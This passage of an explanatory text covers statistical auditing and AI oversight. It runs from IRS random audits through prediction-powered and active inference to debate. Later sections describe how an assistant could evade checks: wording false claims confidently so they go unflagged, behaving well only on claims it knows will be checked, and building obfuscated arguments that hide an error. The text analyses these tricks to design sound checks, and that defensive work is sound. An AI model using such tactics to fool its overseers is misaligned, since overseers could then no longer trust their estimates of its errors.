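They also tested an algorithm that gave extra priority to returns with uncertain predictions. It selected more people with high incomes for audit than the greedy algorithm did, but its audits found no more tax. The model's errors varied more for some kinds of returns than others, and auditing more returns with uncertain predictions did not necessarily uncover more tax.

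### A smaller random sample

The IRS has sharply reduced its research audits. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), the number fell from about 45,000 for tax year 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2006 to 2015. It then fell to 3,400 for 2016 and 1,500 for 2020, before rising to 4,000 for 2021.

The IRS also dropped its traditional method of picking the returns after tax year 2019, and AI models now help select two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, the IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of noncompliance, then draws at random from each group. This resembles the methods in this section, because predictions guide the draw but every return has a chance of selection. For the second, the IRS picks 2,500 returns that are likely to need a large correction.

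Cutting the number of random audits from 14,000 to 1,500 would make the margin of error about three times as wide, if the new design were otherwise no more efficient. The loss can be greater for particular groups. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for working people on low incomes, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. The IRS is looking into adding data from operational audits to its estimates, but this would bring back the selection problem unless the agency can account for how it chose those returns.

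Random selection also can't reveal evasion that auditors miss. The IRS adjusts its estimates for this, and according to GAO, the adjustment raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion. In a pilot study of returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different possible problems than the regular research examiners did.

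The published figures are also getting old. IRS (2024) projected a tax gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, explains that this figure draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, which the agency adjusted to match 2022 filing patterns. The IRS has delayed an update that it had planned for autumn 2025. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* relayed the economist Paul Krugman's remark that there was still no sign of when it would appear. ($606 billion is what remains of the $696 billion after late payments and enforcement.)

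The agency may also find it harder to maintain the new sampling method. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency's research unit said it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. In May 2025, IRS officials said their work on a process for validating the sampling models was on hold because of competing priorities.

### Correcting AI labels with a random sample

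An AI system can label far more items than people can, but some of its labels are wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small random sample of human labels to correct the average of the AI's labels. Let *f* be the AI's label for an item and *Y* the correct one. The estimate is

(average of *f* over the unlabelled items) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the human-labelled sample)

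Suppose an AI judge marks 12% of 100,000 claims as false. People check another 500 claims drawn at random from the same source. The judge marks 11% of these as false, but people find that only 8% are. The judge's rate is three percentage points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all the claims is 12% − 3% = 9%.

This is the doubly robust estimator from the section on recommender logs, with an observation probability that is known and the same for every item. Poor AI labels therefore make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. If the judge and the checkers disagreed on 4% of claims in the example, people would need to label only about half as many claims as they would without the judge.

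Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data with known labels, most of which they hid. They counted how many human labels a researcher would need to conclude with 95% confidence that, for example, more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

| Subject | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 |
| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 |
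| Gene expression | 764 | 900 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |

The savings range from 15% to 60%. In all six cases, treating the predictions as correct would have produced a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

The basic method requires a random, human-labelled sample from the population being studied and a model that was not trained on those labels. A model trained on them would make fewer errors on the sample than on the rest of the population, so the correction would be too small.

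The original formula can give a noisier estimate than human labels alone if the AI's predictions are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a version that multiplies every prediction by a number *λ*. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the AI, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, and with the best *λ* it is never noisier than an estimate from human labels alone.

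### More checks where the model is unsure

Prediction-powered inference gives every item the same chance of a human check. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let this chance vary, so that people can check more of the items on which the model is likely to be wrong. With *O* equal to 1 if someone checks an item and 0 if not, and *p* for the probability of a check, each item contributes

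*f* + *O* × (*Y* − *f*)/*p*

and the estimate is the average over all *n* items. Its variance is

[Var(*Y*) + average of (*Y* − *f*)² × (1/*p* − 1)] / *n*

An item that the model labels correctly adds nothing to the second term, however small *p* is, but a large error with a small *p* adds a lot. For a fixed number of checks, the best *p* for each item is therefore proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's own uncertainty or train a second model to predict how large they will be.

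This goes badly wrong if the model is confident about items it gets wrong, because *p* is then close to zero where the errors are. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling:

*p* = (1 − *τ*) × (probability based on uncertainty) + *τ* × (number of checks / number of items)

Any *τ* above zero gives every item some chance of being checked. They choose *τ* from earlier data when they have it, and set *τ* to 0.5 when the model keeps learning during the survey.

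The method was tested on data with known answers. One test used a Pew Research Center survey about how Joe Biden and Donald Trump communicated after the 2020 election, and a model that predicted respondents' approval from their age, education, party and other background information. The table shows how many fewer labels the method needed for equally precise results.

| Quantity | Labels saved compared with no predictions | Labels saved compared with uniform checks and predictions |
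|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messages | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messages | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Link between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between protein structure and modification | Over 75% | 20–25% |

In three of the four cases, most of the reduction in labels came from using predictions rather than from targeting the checks. For approval of Biden's messages, a researcher who needed 100 labels without predictions would need about 20 with predictions and uniform checks, and about 15 with predictions and targeted checks.

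Targeted checks can also give less precise results than uniform ones, as happened when Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people. When they retrained the model after every 100 responses, targeted checks needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform ones.

Such retraining creates a feedback loop, but the estimate stays unbiased because the software sets each item's probability of being labeled before it decides whether to request the label. That probability may depend on all earlier labels but not on the item's own label.

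A later paper, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), addresses the risk that a weak model's poor uncertainty scores will make estimates very noisy. In *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), Wang, Huo and colleagues extend the method to averages over pairs or larger groups of items, such as the average difference in popularity between two films, which was used earlier to calculate the Gini coefficient. Pairs are harder to observe than single items. If each item independently has a 10% chance of being checked, there is only a 1% chance that both items in a given pair are checked.

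### One hundred checks on a thousand claims

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 70 of which are false, and a model flags 200 of the 1,000 as doubtful. A developer can make about 100 checks and wants to estimate the total number of false claims. The simplest estimate is inverse probability weighting without predictions. Each false claim adds (1 − *p*)/*p* to the variance of this estimate, where *p* is the probability that the claim is checked, and true claims add nothing.

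With uniform checks, every claim has a 10% chance of being checked. The variance of the estimate is 70 × 0.9/0.1 = 630, so the standard deviation is about 25. The estimate should fall between roughly 45 and 95 in about two rounds out of three.

If the developer spent all the checks on flagged claims, each would have a 50% chance and the others none. An equal mix of this rule and uniform checks gives flagged claims a 30% chance and the others 5%. On average, this is 60 + 40 = 100 checks. How well it works depends on how many of the errors the model flagged:

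| Checking rule | 60 of the 70 errors flagged | 10 of the 70 errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all claims | 25 | 25 |
| 30% of flagged claims, 5% of others | 18 | 34 |

The numbers in the table are standard deviations. For the second rule, the variances are

60 × 0.7/0.3 + 10 × 0.95/0.05 = 330 when the flags are good, and

10 × 0.7/0.3 + 60 × 0.95/0.05 = 1,163 when they are bad.

All of these estimates average 70, so bad flags make the estimate noisier without biasing it. If the developer checked only flagged claims, the average estimate would be 60 with good flags and 10 with bad ones.

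When the flags are good, 30% of flagged claims and 1.25% of the others are false, a ratio of 24 to one. The best rule checks flagged claims only about five times as often as the others, because its checking rates differ by a factor of the square root of 24. It would check about 27% of flagged claims and 6% of the others, which is close to the mixed rule.

Using predictions as well helps a little. If the developer starts by guessing 0.3 errors for each flagged claim and 0.0125 for each of the others, the standard deviation falls from 18 to 17 with good flags and stays at 34 with bad ones.

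The developer can't calculate these standard deviations from a single round, because they depend on errors that nobody has found. Even with good flags, there is a 60% chance that the checks will miss all ten unflagged errors. The estimate is then about 60, and the usual formula, applied to the errors found, gives a standard deviation of only about 12, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

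### What the estimate depends on

The developer has to record the probabilities before the draw and then check the claims that are drawn. If reviewers skip some of these claims because they look obviously right, the true chance of checking such claims is lower than the recorded one, and their errors get too little weight. The recorded probabilities are also wrong if someone dislikes a sample and draws another. If nobody manages to check a drawn claim, its result is missing, and dropping the claim brings back the selection problem that the random draw was meant to solve.

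The assistant must not be able to influence the draw itself. It can influence the flags, for example by wording false claims confidently so that the model doesn't flag them. This lowers their probability of being checked from 30% to 5% but raises the weight of each error found by the same factor, so the expected total is unchanged and the estimate is at worst noisier. But if the assistant could tell which claims people were going to check, it could take more care with those. The 100 checks might then find no errors and give an estimate of zero, however many of the other 900 claims were false. The developer can prevent this by drawing the sample only after the assistant has made its claims.

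The verdicts also have to be right, because random selection doesn't correct mistakes made during the check, such as a reviewer accepting an AI's wrong answer or a tax auditor missing evasion.

### When errors are rare

A random sample can miss rare errors. If a share *r* of all claims is false, the chance of finding no error in *n* random checks is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 100 checks without an error, up to about 3% of claims could still be false. To show with the same confidence that an assistant gives dangerous advice less than once in 100,000 answers, people would have to check about 300,000 answers and find no dangerous advice.

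Targeted checks don't remove this limit. Under the rule in the example, about 40 of the checks fall on the 800 unflagged claims. If they find no errors, up to 7% of those claims, or about 58, could still be false. Checking uniformly would put about 80 checks there and lower that upper limit to about 29. The targeted rule therefore estimates the total more precisely when the flags are good, but it is worse at ruling out errors among the unflagged claims.

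AI judges also help less when errors are rare. If one claim in 1,000 is false and the judge disagrees with people on ten in 1,000, the difference between the judge's labels and the human labels has about ten times the variance of the human labels alone, so a developer would get a more precise estimate of the error rate by ignoring the judge.

The standard confidence interval can also be misleading. If the judge marks every claim as true and people find no errors in their sample, neither the judge's labels nor the differences between its labels and people's vary. The formula then gives an interval of zero width around an error rate of zero, as if the error rate were known exactly. The formula relies on an approximation that needs a reasonable number of errors in the sample, but Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't depend on this approximation.

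### Letting an opponent choose the claim

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that may have more knowledge than the people judging them. One AI gives an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims. A second AI is rewarded for showing that the answer is wrong, and it chooses which claim they argue about next. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

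The opponent's incentive is meant to make it look for the error and pick that step for checking, whereas a random draw picks steps regardless of whether they are wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, 100 random checks have a 10% chance of including the wrong step. An opponent that knows where the error is needs only one check.

However, people can't use the claims they judged in a debate to estimate how many of the others are false, because the opponent chose those claims with unknown probabilities. If no claim turns out to be wrong, the argument may be sound, or the opponent may have failed to find the error. The opponent is also an AI whose outputs determine what people observe, so if it consistently overlooks one kind of error, nobody learns about that kind.

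The main objection is that the opponent may be unable to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which the first AI chooses smaller claims so that exactly one is wrong, but neither AI can work out which one in a feasible amount of time. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still have to guess which claim is wrong. With 1,000 claims, its guess has a 0.1% chance of being correct, no better than a single random check.

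The paper's answer is to have the second AI, called the estimator, state a probability that each claim is true instead of naming the false one. In the simplest case, it can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. That implies one expected error, which is enough to undermine an argument that needs every step to be right. The first AI, the prover, can then try to win by showing that a particular probability is too high or too low. But it would have to identify the false claim to do that, and in an obfuscated argument it can't identify it either.

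The proof relies on computational indistinguishability. If no feasible calculation can tell the false claim from the true ones, the prover cannot defend better probabilities than the estimator's equal ones. The guarantee also assumes stability, meaning that small errors in these probabilities do not change the answer to the main question. This is a serious restriction, because one wrong step may make a long chain of reasoning fail. The proof is about idealised debaters, and it doesn't show that training would produce AI systems that follow these strategies.

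A developer could also combine debate with random checks, much as the IRS runs two kinds of audit. Debate would direct most of the human effort to claims that an opponent had reason to dispute. People would also judge a random sample of the undisputed claims to estimate how often opponents miss an error, down to the 3/*n* limit.
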